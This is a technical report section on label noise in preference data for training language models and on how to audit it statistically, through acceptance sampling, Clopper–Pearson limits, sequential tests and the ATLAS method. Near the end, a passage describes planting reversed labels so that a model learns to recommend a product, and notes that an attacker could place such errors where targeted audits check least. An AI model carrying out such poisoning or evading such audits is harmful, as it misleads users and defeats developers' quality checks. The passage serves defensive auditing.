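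Its results are also evidence against relying on a corrected loss alone. On uncleaned data, rDPO scored below plain DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH. A badly chosen flip rate might explain why this conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues. Cleaning by majority vote raised rDPO's score on HH to 5.39, still below plain DPO's score without cleaning.

### Random flips and systematic judge errors

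Tolerances taken from these curves assume that random flips do about as much harm as a real pipeline's errors. Gao and colleagues offer the best evidence for this. Besides random flips, they tested flips that were more likely on close pairs, and labels from a reward model with random error added to each score. All three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate. Im and Li also saw similar trends for random flips and for flips concentrated on close pairs. They expect the average chance of a flip to determine the result when that chance varies from pair to pair.

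None of these simulated errors consistently favours one kind of response, as a judge biased toward long answers would. Random error in the scores helps the longer response as often as the shorter one, so more data averages it out, but more data does not remove a consistent bias. Where 80% of the labels in a group are wrong, as in the earlier example of pairs whose better response is the shorter one, the signal is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. More pairs from the same judge would increase the model's confidence in the wrong order. The formula 1/(1 − 2e)² does not show this reversal, because squaring removes the minus sign.

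Im and Li also expect more harm when the wrong labels fall in the worst possible places, though they did not prove how much. Their experiments show that tolerance for wrong labels depends on the kind of data, so the same noise rate can do more damage in one part of a dataset than in another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two topics, willingness to make acausal trades and desire to remove safety precautions. The model's internal representations separated the two sides of the first topic 3.6 times as widely as those of the second, and its accuracy on the first topic held up at higher flip rates.

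Evidence from real data suggests the same. Skywork's reward model did not improve with 12 million uncurated pairs, which would be surprising if more data could average out the noise in them. The pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged in HH were concentrated on one type of prompt. A curve made with random flips is therefore best treated as the optimistic case, but no experiment described here compares a consistent judge bias with random flips at the same overall rate, so the size of the difference is unknown.

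### Choosing a tolerance

A developer who can do several training runs should make a noise curve from their own data. They would train with, say, 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% added flips, repeat each run to measure chance variation, and record whatever result matters for the product. The total noise must include the errors already present, so adding 10% flips to a dataset with 5% noise gives 14%. The tolerance is the total noise at which the result has worsened as much as the developer will accept, minus a margin for systematic errors.

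Without such runs, the developer can decide what share c of the data's value they are willing to lose. Solving (1 − 2e)² = 1 − c gives

e = (1 − √(1 − c)) / 2.

A loss of 10% corresponds to a tolerance of 2.6%, a loss of 20% to 5.3%, and a loss of half to 14.6%.

If all label errors were random, developers would have little reason to be strict about them. At 5% noise, a developer needs about 74,100 pairs to match 60,000 clean ones. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that an automated pair costs $0.01 to $0.02, so the extra 14,100 pairs would cost less than $300. Even at 20% noise, the extra pairs would cost roughly $1,100 to $2,100.

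The stronger reason for a low tolerance is systematic error, which more pairs from the same pipeline cannot fix. A noise rate of 5% in 60,000 pairs allows 3,000 wrong labels. These do little harm if they are spread evenly, but if they all fall in a group of 6,000 pairs about medical advice, half of that group's labels are wrong and a model would learn nothing useful from it. For general training data, 5% is a reasonable overall tolerance if the developer also sets limits for the groups that matter most.

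The acceptable error rate depends on the use. A developer with few pairs and no way to get more has reason to be stricter, because each lost pair matters more. The rate also depends on the model. With 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF flipped, the 7-billion-parameter base model that Shen and colleagues tested kept 79% of its accuracy, while the 350-million-parameter one kept 89%. Test sets need much cleaner labels than training sets. If 5% of the test labels were wrong, a flawless judge would score 95%, about what the best judge in Kohli's tests already scored.

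A 5% limit also makes sense only if the audit counts clear errors and excludes matters of taste, because careful reviewers disagree on far more than 5% of pairs.

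## A fixed-size audit of 60,000 preference pairs

Once a developer has chosen a tolerance, an auditor has to check enough pairs to show that the dataset meets it. In the simplest audit, the auditor chooses the size of the random sample in advance and passes the dataset if the sample contains no more than a stated number of wrong labels. Factories have tested batches of goods this way for about a century, and the same calculations work for preference pairs.

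### Acceptance sampling

Engineers call this method acceptance sampling. It grew out of work on telephone equipment in the 1920s. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to decide whether a buyer should accept a batch of goods, or "lot", while minimizing the cost of inspection. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) defines their terms, which are still in use. The lot tolerance is the share of defective pieces that the buyer will allow in a lot. The consumer's risk is the probability that a lot exactly at the tolerance passes, and the producer's risk is the probability that a lot of normal quality fails.

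One of their examples has lots of 1,000 pieces, a tolerance of 3% and a factory whose output is normally 0.45% defective. Checking 75 pieces and allowing no defects holds the consumer's risk to 10%, but it fails 28.7% of normal lots. Checking 170 pieces and allowing two defects gives the consumer the same protection and fails only 4.2%. Inspectors had to examine every piece in a failed lot, so the larger sample reduced the average number of pieces inspected per lot from 340 to 205.

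Military purchasing spread the method. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) describes how the Second World War created a need to assure the quality of wartime material, and how Bell Laboratories staff helped develop the sampling plans. The version in the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) lists "data or records" among the things inspectors can sample. The closest current equivalent is the third edition of the International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), published in January.

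Both of these standards can mislead a developer with a single dataset. They index their plans by the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the highest average defect rate that a buyer considers satisfactory over a long series of lots. The plans pass most lots at that rate, so data that passes a plan with an AQL of 5% may still have more than 5% wrong labels. For example, a plan that checks 200 pairs and allows 15 wrong labels would pass data with 5% noise about 96% of the time, which suits an AQL of 5%, but it would also pass data with 8% noise almost half the time. The Department of Defense warns that the AQL alone does not describe the buyer's protection for an individual lot.

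The 2026 edition is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and its rules tighten inspection when quality falls. It could suit a developer whose pipeline produces a new batch every week. The second part of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), is a better fit for a one-off dataset because it covers isolated lots. It indexes its plans by limiting quality, which plays the same role as the tolerance here.

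### Plans that allow no wrong labels

A zero-failure plan passes a dataset only if the sample contains no wrong label. Suppose the noise rate is exactly p, the tolerance. Each random pair then has a probability of 1 − p of being right, and all n pairs in the sample are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be no more than the consumer's risk δ:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

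The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. An error-free sample is even less likely at noise rates above p, so the same n is large enough for every rate at or above the tolerance. For a tolerance of 5% and a consumer's risk of 5% (usually called 95% confidence), n ≥ 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 checks.

| Tolerance | Checks at 90% confidence | Checks at 95% | Checks at 99% |
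|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, n is about 3/p (the rule of three). Halving the tolerance p doubles n, and raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases n by about half.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, apply the same formula to the number of relevant documents that a search filter has missed. They also prove that choosing items more cleverly could not reduce the number of checks very much. Suppose an audit has to rule out m or more bad items among N, with a consumer's risk of δ, and has to pass a collection with no bad items with probability at least 1 − β. It must then check at least (1 − β − δ)N/m items on average, even if it chooses each item based on earlier results. For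 60,000 pairs and 3,000 wrong labels, with β close to zero, this minimum is 19 checks. The simple random audit needs about three times as many, and that ratio is roughly the same for any small tolerance.

The consumer's risk is the probability that a dataset with noise at the tolerance passes, which differs from the probability that a dataset that has passed is bad. Suppose 90% of a developer's datasets have 5% noise and the other 10% have 1%. The 59-check plan passes 4.8% of the noisier datasets and 55% of the cleaner ones, so about 44% of the datasets that pass have 5% noise. A dataset that passes is much more likely to be good if the pipeline already has a good record.

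The calculation also assumes that the auditor fixed the rule before seeing any results. An auditor who finds one wrong label in 59 might check 34 more pairs and apply a plan that allows one error in 93, but doing so raises the consumer's risk from 5% to 7.5%. Repeating a failed audit on fresh samples of the same data is worse, because a dataset with 5% noise has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five such audits. Plans in which the auditor looks at results along the way can be valid, but their sample sizes have to allow for it.

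Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also conclude that if a developer examines the mislabeled pairs in a failed audit and changes the pipeline to avoid those errors, the audited pairs are no longer a fair test of the new version. The repaired dataset needs a new random sample.

### Why the size of the dataset hardly matters

The formula for n does not contain the size of the dataset. A random pair has a 5% chance of being wrong whether the dataset has 3,000 wrong labels among 60,000 or 1.3 million among 26 million. Strictly, (1 − p)ⁿ describes an auditor who might draw the same pair twice. Real auditors don't return a pair to the pool, so each correct pair they remove leaves a slightly higher share of wrong ones behind. The exact probability of finding no wrong label is then

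(N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1),

where N is the number of pairs in the dataset and M the number of wrong labels. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric calculation.

| Pairs in the dataset | Checks for a 5% tolerance |
|---|---|
| 200 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 57 |
| 60,000 | 59 |
| 26 million | 59 |

For 60,000 pairs, the exact calculation lowers the requirement from 299 to 298 checks at a tolerance of 1%, and from 2,995 to 2,921 at 0.1%. The finite-population correction summarises this effect by multiplying an estimate's margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which is 0.9995 for 59 checks and 0.975 for 2,995. An auditor can ignore the correction until the sample reaches perhaps a tenth of the dataset. Ignoring it is also the safe choice, because the uncorrected formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary.

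Sampling a fixed percentage of the data checks too many pairs in a large dataset and too few in a small one. At 1%, an audit of 60,000 pairs would check 600, far more than a 5% tolerance requires. An audit of 1,000 pairs would check only ten, and if 5% of the labels were wrong, all ten would still be correct 60% of the time.

### Allowing some wrong labels

A zero-failure plan uses the fewest checks for a given tolerance, but it often fails good data. If the true noise rate is 1%, a dataset has only a 55% chance of passing the 59-check plan with its 5% tolerance. Allowing some wrong labels in a larger sample reduces this problem. If c is the number allowed, a dataset with noise rate e passes with probability

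P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) eᵏ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. To design a plan, the auditor picks c, sets e equal to the tolerance and finds the smallest n that brings this probability down to 5%. For a tolerance of 5%, the result is 93 checks with one wrong label allowed, 124 with two and 336 with ten.

A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the probability of passing against the true noise rate. A perfect plan would pass everything below the tolerance and fail everything above it, so its curve would drop vertically at the tolerance. Real curves slope, and larger samples make them steeper. The table gives points on the curves of four plans.

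| True noise rate | 59 checks, none wrong | 93 checks, up to 1 wrong | 124 checks, up to 2 wrong | 336 checks, up to 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 55% | 92% |
| 3% | 17% | 23% | 28% | 57% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All four plans protect the user of the data equally at 5% noise, but the producer's risk at 2% noise falls from 70% in the smallest plan to 8% in the largest.

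Dodge and Romig's way of counting the work includes the checks that follow a failed audit. If the noise rate is 1% and a failed audit means checking all 60,000 pairs, the dataset fails the 59-check audit 45% of the time, so that plan leads to about 26,900 checks on average. The dataset almost never fails the 336-check audit, which leads to about 380 on average. Few developers would check a whole dataset by hand, but they might discard it or spend a week looking for a fault that isn't there. The larger audit's 277 extra checks would cost about $360 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 each.

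ISO's 2026 edition drops the ready-made curves and explains in an annex how to construct them. A spreadsheet can do this with its binomial distribution function. A developer should check the curve at a realistic guess of the noise rate before the audit, because a plan with only a 30% chance of passing acceptable data is seldom worth carrying out.

### From a count of errors to an interval

A pass or fail result leaves out some of the information in the sample, so an auditor can also report the range of noise rates consistent with the number of errors found. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives this range without assuming that the error count follows a bell curve.

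To find its upper limit, the auditor tries higher and higher noise rates until a count as low as the observed one becomes improbable. Suppose a sample of 100 pairs has three wrong labels. At a noise rate of 5%, three or fewer wrong labels would turn up about a quarter of the time, so 5% is still plausible. At 7.57%, they would turn up only 5% of the time. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore 7.57%. In general it is

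U = the largest q for which P(a sample of n has k or fewer wrong labels, at noise rate q) ≥ δ,

where k is the number of wrong labels found. If k is zero, U = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is 4.95% for 59 checks. A dataset passes a plan exactly when its upper limit is no higher than the tolerance, so the plan and the limit are two forms of the same calculation.

Similarly, the lower limit is the noise rate below which a count at least as high as the observed one would be improbable. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk at each end. For ten wrong labels in 200 pairs, it runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. The usual textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 2.0% to 8.0%. It understates the upper limit, which is the one that matters to an auditor. It also fails when a sample has no wrong labels, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

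Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the Clopper–Pearson interval is called "exact" because its coverage is guaranteed, not because it is as short as possible. The number of wrong labels is always a whole number, so a 95% interval usually contains the true rate somewhat more than 95% of the time. This makes the interval wider than it strictly needs to be, which is reasonable for an audit that has to back up a claim about data quality.

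### When the tolerance is close to the true rate

Automated pipelines often produce data with several per cent noise. In the constructed four-stage pipeline, the judge that keeps 30% of wrong pairs leaves a noise rate of 5.4%. This dataset should fail an audit with a 5% tolerance, and larger samples would make the failure more certain. But its noise is below 10%, and a developer might want to certify that.

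A zero-failure plan is a poor way to do this. At 95% confidence, it needs only 29 checks for a 10% tolerance, but data with 5.4% noise has just a 20% chance of getting through them without an error. For a 6% tolerance, the plan needs 49 checks and the same data has a 7% chance of passing, hardly more than the 5% chance for data exactly at the limit. To have an 80% chance of passing, the data needs a noise rate of about one-thirteenth of the tolerance, which is below 0.4% for a 5% tolerance.

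The developer therefore needs a plan that allows errors, with a sample large enough to distinguish the true rate from the tolerance. A common approximation based on the bell curve is

n ≈ [(1.645 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(e(1 − e))) / (p − e)]²,

where p is the tolerance and e the expected noise rate. The constant 1.645 corresponds to a 5% consumer's risk and 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing. For e = 5.4%, the formula gives about 220 checks for a tolerance of 10% and about 9,400 for a tolerance of 6%.

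The approximation is close to the exact binomial results. The table gives the smallest plan that has a consumer's risk of at most 5% and passes data with 5.4% noise at least 80% of the time.

| Claim to certify | Checks | Wrong labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 215 | 14 |
| Below 8% | about 590 | 36 |
| Below 7% | about 1,430 | 84 |
| Below 6% | about 9,300 | 520 |

The sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the tolerance and the true rate. Moving the tolerance from 10% to 6% shrinks the gap from 4.6 percentage points to 0.6 and multiplies the number of comparisons by more than 40. At $1.30 per comparison, the audit costs $280 at the 10% tolerance and about $12,100 at 6%, which is at least ten times the cost of the 60,000 automated pairs. The developer would then do better to spend the money on a cleaner pipeline or accept the weaker claim.

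Dataset size matters for the largest of these audits because 9,300 checks would cover 15.5% of the 60,000 pairs. The finite-population correction reduces the number needed to roughly 8,000. Even with the correction, certifying that the noise is below 5.5% would take about 50,000 checks, which is close to checking every pair.

The developer has to guess the true noise rate before choosing such a plan, perhaps from the stage error rates or a small preliminary sample. A bad guess can make the audit larger than necessary or more likely to fail, but it does not weaken the protection, because the consumer's risk depends only on the tolerance, the sample size and the number of errors allowed. Dodge and Romig advise overestimating the defect rate when in doubt, since overestimating wastes less inspection than underestimating by the same amount.

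### What published audits can establish

Papers that introduce automated datasets often report a human check of 50 to 500 items. By the Clopper–Pearson limit, even a check that found no errors could at most support a claim that the noise rate is below 5.8% for 50 items, 3.0% for 100 and 0.6% for 500.

The rewriting step in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, a 2026 study, could make a rejected response better than the chosen one. The study reports an audit of 100 pairs from each of two pipelines. One used Google's Gemini models to rewrite and filter pairs for a test set, and the other used GPT-4o to produce training data. Two doctoral students judged each pair separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The chosen response was still better in 97 of the Gemini pairs and 96 of the GPT-4o pairs.

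The study concludes that its automated construction is reliable. The audit found three reversals in 100 pairs from one pipeline and four in 100 from the other, which puts the upper limits on their reversal rates at 7.6% and 8.9%. Both pipelines would therefore pass an audit with a 10% tolerance but fail one with a 5% tolerance. Their true rates may well be below 5%, but 100 pairs are too few to show this.

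The samples are much too small to give reliable error rates for individual types of bias. The researchers divided each sample of 100 pairs among seven types, such as a bias toward longer answers or attractive formatting, which left 12 to 16 pairs for each. In the Gemini data, two of the 16 pairs on formatting were reversed, which is compatible with a reversal rate as high as 34%. None of the 12 pairs on citing authorities was reversed, but that is still compatible with a rate as high as 22%.

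These rates also differ from noise rates as this report defines them, because they exclude errors in the source data. The students saw the original label and judged whether the response preferred before the rewrite would still be preferred afterwards, so a faithful rewrite of a wrongly labeled pair counted as a success. The audit therefore measured only the reversals that rewriting caused and filtering missed.

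The check behind SynthAVE, the e-commerce dataset, supports a stronger claim. At the unfavourable end of its published interval, 3.3% of the labels are wrong, which is within a 5% tolerance.

### Whether 59 pairs would have exposed the UltraFeedback error

The scoring error in UltraFeedback, which gave some of the worst responses top marks, affected about 3% of the pairs. A random sample of 59 pairs would have had a 1 − 0.97⁵⁹ = 83% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 99 pairs would have had a 95% chance. If the error affected only 1.4% of the pairs, the lowest estimate considered earlier, the chance with 59 pairs is 56%.

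A reviewer would probably have recognised such a pair as wrong, because the chosen responses were often empty or evasive. The dataset would have failed a zero-failure audit as a result, but it would very likely have failed anyway. At a total noise rate of 4%, near the low end of the plausible range, a sample of 59 pairs has a 91% chance of including at least one wrong label. At 12%, the sample includes seven wrong labels on average, and only one or two of them would come from the bug. To find the bug, someone would have had to look at what the wrong pairs had in common.

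## Audits that stop early and audits by subgroup

A fixed-size audit sets the number of checks before anyone knows how noisy the data is, and its overall error rate can hide a badly labeled subgroup. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, an audit method that chooses which labels to check next and lets the auditor stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. ATLAS addresses the first problem directly and helps with the second.

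Its main test used 33,403 wildlife records from camera traps in Kenya, where conservation projects earn payments that depend on the species recorded. Experts had already corrected every label, so the researchers could replay audits and compare the results with the truth. ATLAS needed a median of 603 checks to measure the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier sequential method and 4,154 for a standard fixed-size bound.

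### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary interval

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate when the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor who recalculates the interval after every few checks and stops at the first good result has several chances to stop on a result that is good only by luck.

Extending a failed audit from 59 pairs to 93 raises the consumer's risk from 5% to 7.5%, and each further extension raises it more. If the auditor continues to 124 pairs with two wrong labels allowed, and so on up to 208 pairs with five, a dataset with exactly 5% noise has about a 13% chance of passing at least one of the six plans.

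Medical researchers have long known about this problem in clinical trials. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, testing accumulating data at the 5% level gives a false alarm 14% of the time with five looks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps testing until a result looks significant will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no real effect.

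A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each check, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) report in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that these intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones. Because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval twice as wide would need four times as many checks to reach the same precision.

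An auditor with a limited budget can use the narrower intervals that Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) construct in *Confidence Horizons*. With these intervals, the auditor can check the results only between a first and a last sample size. Their guarantee is a large-sample approximation, so they are less suitable when the auditor expects to find only a handful of wrong labels.

### Betting against a noise rate

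Many modern confidence sequences rest on an argument about gambling, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) develop in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To rule out a noise rate of 10%, the auditor bets against it with imaginary money:

1. The auditor starts with a capital of 1.
2. Before each check, the auditor picks a stake λ, using only the results so far. The check multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(0.10 − X), where X is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With λ = 0.5, a right label multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55.
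3. If the noise rate really is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The game is fair, and no choice of stakes makes money on average.
4. If the capital reaches 20, the auditor rules out 10%.

Ville's inequality makes the last step safe. Suppose the auditor stops when the capital reaches 20. The game is fair, so the average capital at the end cannot exceed 1. If more than 5% of audits reached 20, the average would be above 1. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks.

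To get an interval, the auditor plays this game once against each possible noise rate, using the same checks every time. The rates not yet ruled out form the confidence sequence. A two-sided interval needs bets in both directions, each with a threshold of 40.

The stake, λ, determines how far a wrong label sets the audit back. At λ = 0.5, ruling out a 10% error rate takes 62 checks if every label is right, and each wrong label cancels the gain from about 12 right ones. At the highest possible stake, 1.11, a right label multiplies the capital by 1.11 and a wrong one reduces it to zero. Ruling out a 10% error rate then takes 29 checks without an error, which is exactly the zero-failure plan.

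Simulations support the theory. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) reports one with an event rate of 10%, in which an ordinary test's false alarm rate rose quickly the more often the data were checked, while the rates of betting-style tests stayed bounded.

### Wald's test

The idea of stopping early is much older than the betting argument. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for industrial quality control during the Second World War. It compares two noise rates, such as 5.4% for acceptable data and 10% for unacceptable data. After n checks with k wrong labels, the ratio of their probabilities is

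R = (0.10 / 0.054)ᵏ × (0.90 / 0.946)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

A high R favours 10%, and a low R favours 5.4%. For a consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of 20%, Wald's rule passes the data when R falls to 0.05 / 0.80 = 1/16 and fails it when R rises to 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. Taking logarithms turns these limits into two parallel lines:

- pass if k ≤ 0.0748n − 4.16
- fail if k ≥ 0.0748n + 2.34.

The data can pass after 56 checks at the earliest if the auditor finds no errors, or after 69 if the auditor finds one. After 100 checks, the data passes if three or fewer labels are wrong and fails if ten or more are wrong. Otherwise, the auditor continues.

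The test needs about 140 to 150 checks on average if the noise rate is 5.4%, and 80 to 100 if it is 10%. The comparable fixed-size plan always needs 215. But a single audit using the test can take more than 215 checks, especially if the true noise rate is between 5.4% and 10%.

Wald's test is also a bet. For someone who expects an error rate of 5.4%, the stake against a rate of 10% that grows capital fastest in the long run is 0.51. It multiplies the capital by 1.051 for a right label and by 0.54 for a wrong one, which are the reciprocals of the ratios in R. The test's weakness is that it is tuned to a single expected rate. Howard and colleagues point out that a confidence sequence built from it never shrinks to zero width. Newer methods avoid this by adjusting the stakes as results come in.

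### How ATLAS uses fewer checks

ATLAS applies the betting argument to an estimate that has less random scatter than a simple count of errors. For the Kenyan data it sorts the records into 46 groups by their original species label. At each step it predicts every group's error rate from the checks so far, draws a group, and checks a random record from it. It then estimates the overall error rate as

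Z = predicted overall rate + w × (X − predicted rate in the group),

where X is again 1 for a wrong label, and w is the group's unchecked records as a share of the whole dataset, divided by the probability of drawing that group. The weight w corrects for checking some groups more often than others. The average of Z equals the true error rate even if the predictions are bad, so bad predictions can make an audit longer but cannot invalidate it.

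The table gives the median number of checks over 100 runs for a margin of two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The other three datasets are CIFAR-10N (photographs with crowd-sourced labels), ReImageNet (photographs from a standard test set) and CleanCoNLL (names in news text).

| Dataset and error rate | ATLAS | ATLAS, random choice | Earlier sequential method | Fixed-size bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
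| Kenya, about 18% | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 4,154 |
| CIFAR-10N, about 17% | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 4,332 |
| ReImageNet, 8.1% | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 4,112 |
| CleanCoNLL, 1.2% | 281 | 293 | 435 | 4,670 |

The earlier method comes from *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). It starts by treating every possible number of wrong labels as equally plausible, and rules out a number once the checks have made it far less plausible than at the start.

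Most of ATLAS's advantage on the Kenyan data comes from its predictions. With every prediction fixed at 50%, it needed about 2,450 checks. Learning the predictions reduced this to 814 when the items to check were picked at random, and to 603 when ATLAS chose them.

The fixed-size figure of 4,154 makes the gain look larger than it is. It comes from Serfling's inequality, which assumes the greatest possible scatter whatever the true error rate. The usual textbook formula needs 1,481 checks if the auditor knows the scatter in advance, and the Clopper–Pearson interval would need only slightly more. ATLAS still needs less than half as many, and it doesn't require a good guess beforehand. In 94 of 100 runs, its intervals contained the true rate at all 5,000 checks, which is consistent with its 95.5% guarantee.

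Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version, which lacks this guarantee, to estimate species diversity. It needed 250 checks, compared with 1,625 for ATLAS. Its intervals contained the true value when the run stopped in 96 of 100 runs, but at every look in only 71.

### When choosing what to check pays

Survey statisticians divide a sample between strata with a rule called Neyman allocation. To estimate an overall error rate as precisely as possible, the number of checks in each stratum should be proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of pairs in the stratum and p is its error rate. The most checks therefore go to strata with many pairs and error rates near 50%.

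Suppose 54,000 of 60,000 pairs have 2% noise and the other 6,000 have 40%, so the overall rate is 5.8%. Estimating that rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 525 checks with a simple random sample. Sampling each group in proportion to its size and combining the two rates takes 400. Neyman allocation, which puts 28% of the checks in the smaller group, takes about 295.

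An auditor does not know these rates in advance, so ATLAS uses its predictions instead. It also makes 30% of its draws in proportion to group size alone, in case a prediction is wrong. This reduced the number of checks by 26% on the Kenyan data but only 9% on ReImageNet. The likely reason is that ReImageNet has 964 groups of about 32 images each. An audit of 1,394 checks covers only one or two images per group, which is too few to learn which groups have many label errors.

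Bad predictions can make targeted audits worse than random ones. When Lin and colleagues reversed the ranking of the groups for the first 100 checks, targeted audits of the Kenyan data took 17% longer than random ones. When they reversed it for the whole audit, 35 of 100 audits failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks.

Choosing which labels to check saves the most work when only some labels affect the result. On ReImageNet, estimating an accuracy score for 351 classes of human-made objects took 2,250 checks with targeted choice and 7,638 with random choice, because many of the randomly chosen images had little effect on the score.

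### Data that arrives as a stream

A pipeline that produces pairs continuously has no finished dataset to sample. Harold Dodge, who helped invent acceptance sampling, published a plan for continuous production in 1943. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction f. As soon as a sampled item is bad, the inspector goes back to checking everything.

If the inspector also corrects every error found, and the incoming noise rate e is steady, the long-run share of pairs checked is

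F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − e)ⁱ),

and the noise rate after inspection is e(1 − F). With i = 21 and f = 10%, the outgoing rate stays just below 5% whatever the incoming rate is:

| Incoming noise | Share of pairs checked | Outgoing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 5.4% | 26% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 92% | 1.5% |

The plan reacts quickly to a sudden fault. If a parser starts reversing half of all labels, an inspector checking one pair in ten will find the first wrong label after about 20 pairs. But the plan is expensive for preference data. At 5.4% noise, checking about 15,800 of every 60,000 pairs at $1.30 each would cost about $20,500. A developer could keep the rule but stop the pipeline and look for the fault when Dodge's plan calls for checking every item. This would lose the guarantee about outgoing noise, because nobody would correct the pairs.

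### Bad strata behind a good average

If a dataset has ten strata of 6,000 pairs each, nine with 1% noise and one with 30%, the overall rate is 3.9%. This meets a 5% tolerance even though the noisiest stratum is unfit for use. A clean audit of 59 random pairs doesn't show that every stratum is fit for use either, because only about six of those pairs come from each stratum, and six clean checks only rule out noise above 39%.

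To put an upper limit of 5% on the label error rate in all ten strata at once, the auditor divides the 5% consumer's risk equally among them. Each stratum gets 0.5%, and the zero-failure formula then gives ln 0.005 / ln 0.95 = 103.3, or 104 clean checks per stratum and 1,040 in all. Small strata need fewer checks, but one with only 100 pairs still needs 65. With 20 strata, each needs 117 checks, or 2,340 in all. Dividing the risk this way is valid even if the strata's results are related.

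The auditor needs this stricter standard if the developer will discard the strata that fail and train on the others. With only 59 checks per stratum, if ten strata each had exactly 5% noise, there is a 39% chance that at least one would pass. If the developer will instead reject the whole dataset when any stratum fails, 59 checks per stratum are enough, because any one bad stratum has at most a 5% chance of passing.

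Both plans often reject good data. A stratum with 1% noise has only a 35% chance of passing 104 checks without an error, and ten such strata will almost certainly not all pass. Most developers would need larger samples that allow a few errors. Very bad strata take few checks to find. If half the labels in a stratum on medical advice are wrong, six random checks will include at least one wrong label 98% of the time.

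The best allocation for estimating the overall rate differs from the best one for setting a separate limit on each stratum. Neyman allocation assigns few checks to a small stratum, but a limit on that stratum needs about as many checks as a limit on a large one. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10N, estimating the overall error rate took 790 checks, while estimating the average accuracy of the three worst classes with a margin of 5% of its value took 3,850.

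### Rare and planted errors

Some errors matter even though they are too few to affect any noise rate. Suppose that, in a dataset of 60,000 pairs, someone reverses the labels on 30 pairs (0.05%) that mention a particular product, so that the model learns to recommend it. A random audit of 59 pairs has a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and an audit of 1,040 pairs has a 41% chance. A 95% chance requires auditing about 5,700 pairs.

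Choosing which pairs to check more cleverly cannot close this gap without further information. By the minimum that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved, ruling out 30 bad pairs among 60,000 takes at least about 1,900 checks on average. Targeted selection may even make things worse. ATLAS assigns fewer checks to groups with a good record, so someone who knew the method would plant errors there.

Planted errors may also look correct. A reviewer who sees one pair at a time may find nothing wrong with a mildly favourable mention of a product, because the error is visible only across many pairs.

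Knowing where errors are likely helps much more than a larger sample. If the auditor suspects that the planted pairs involve the product and finds 300 pairs that mention it, a random sample of 28 of those has a 95% chance of including a planted pair. Sorting the data, as Argilla did with UltraFeedback, can also reveal such a group. Neither search gives a noise rate for the whole dataset, so a developer who worries about sabotage needs both a random audit and a search for suspicious groups.

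### From wildlife records to preference pairs

ATLAS's guarantee would hold for preference pairs, because it depends only on the random draws and correct reference labels. The savings are less certain to carry over.

Auditing by subgroup first requires a way of grouping pairs that predicts errors. A species label itself helps predict errors, since some animals are easy to confuse. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" don't, so the auditor would have to group pairs by task type, source, difference in length or the judge's confidence. Some of these may be of little use. In Skywork's tests, language models did worse on subjective pairs than on objective ones, but the gap is so small that grouping by objectivity would save less than 2% of the checks, even with the best allocation.

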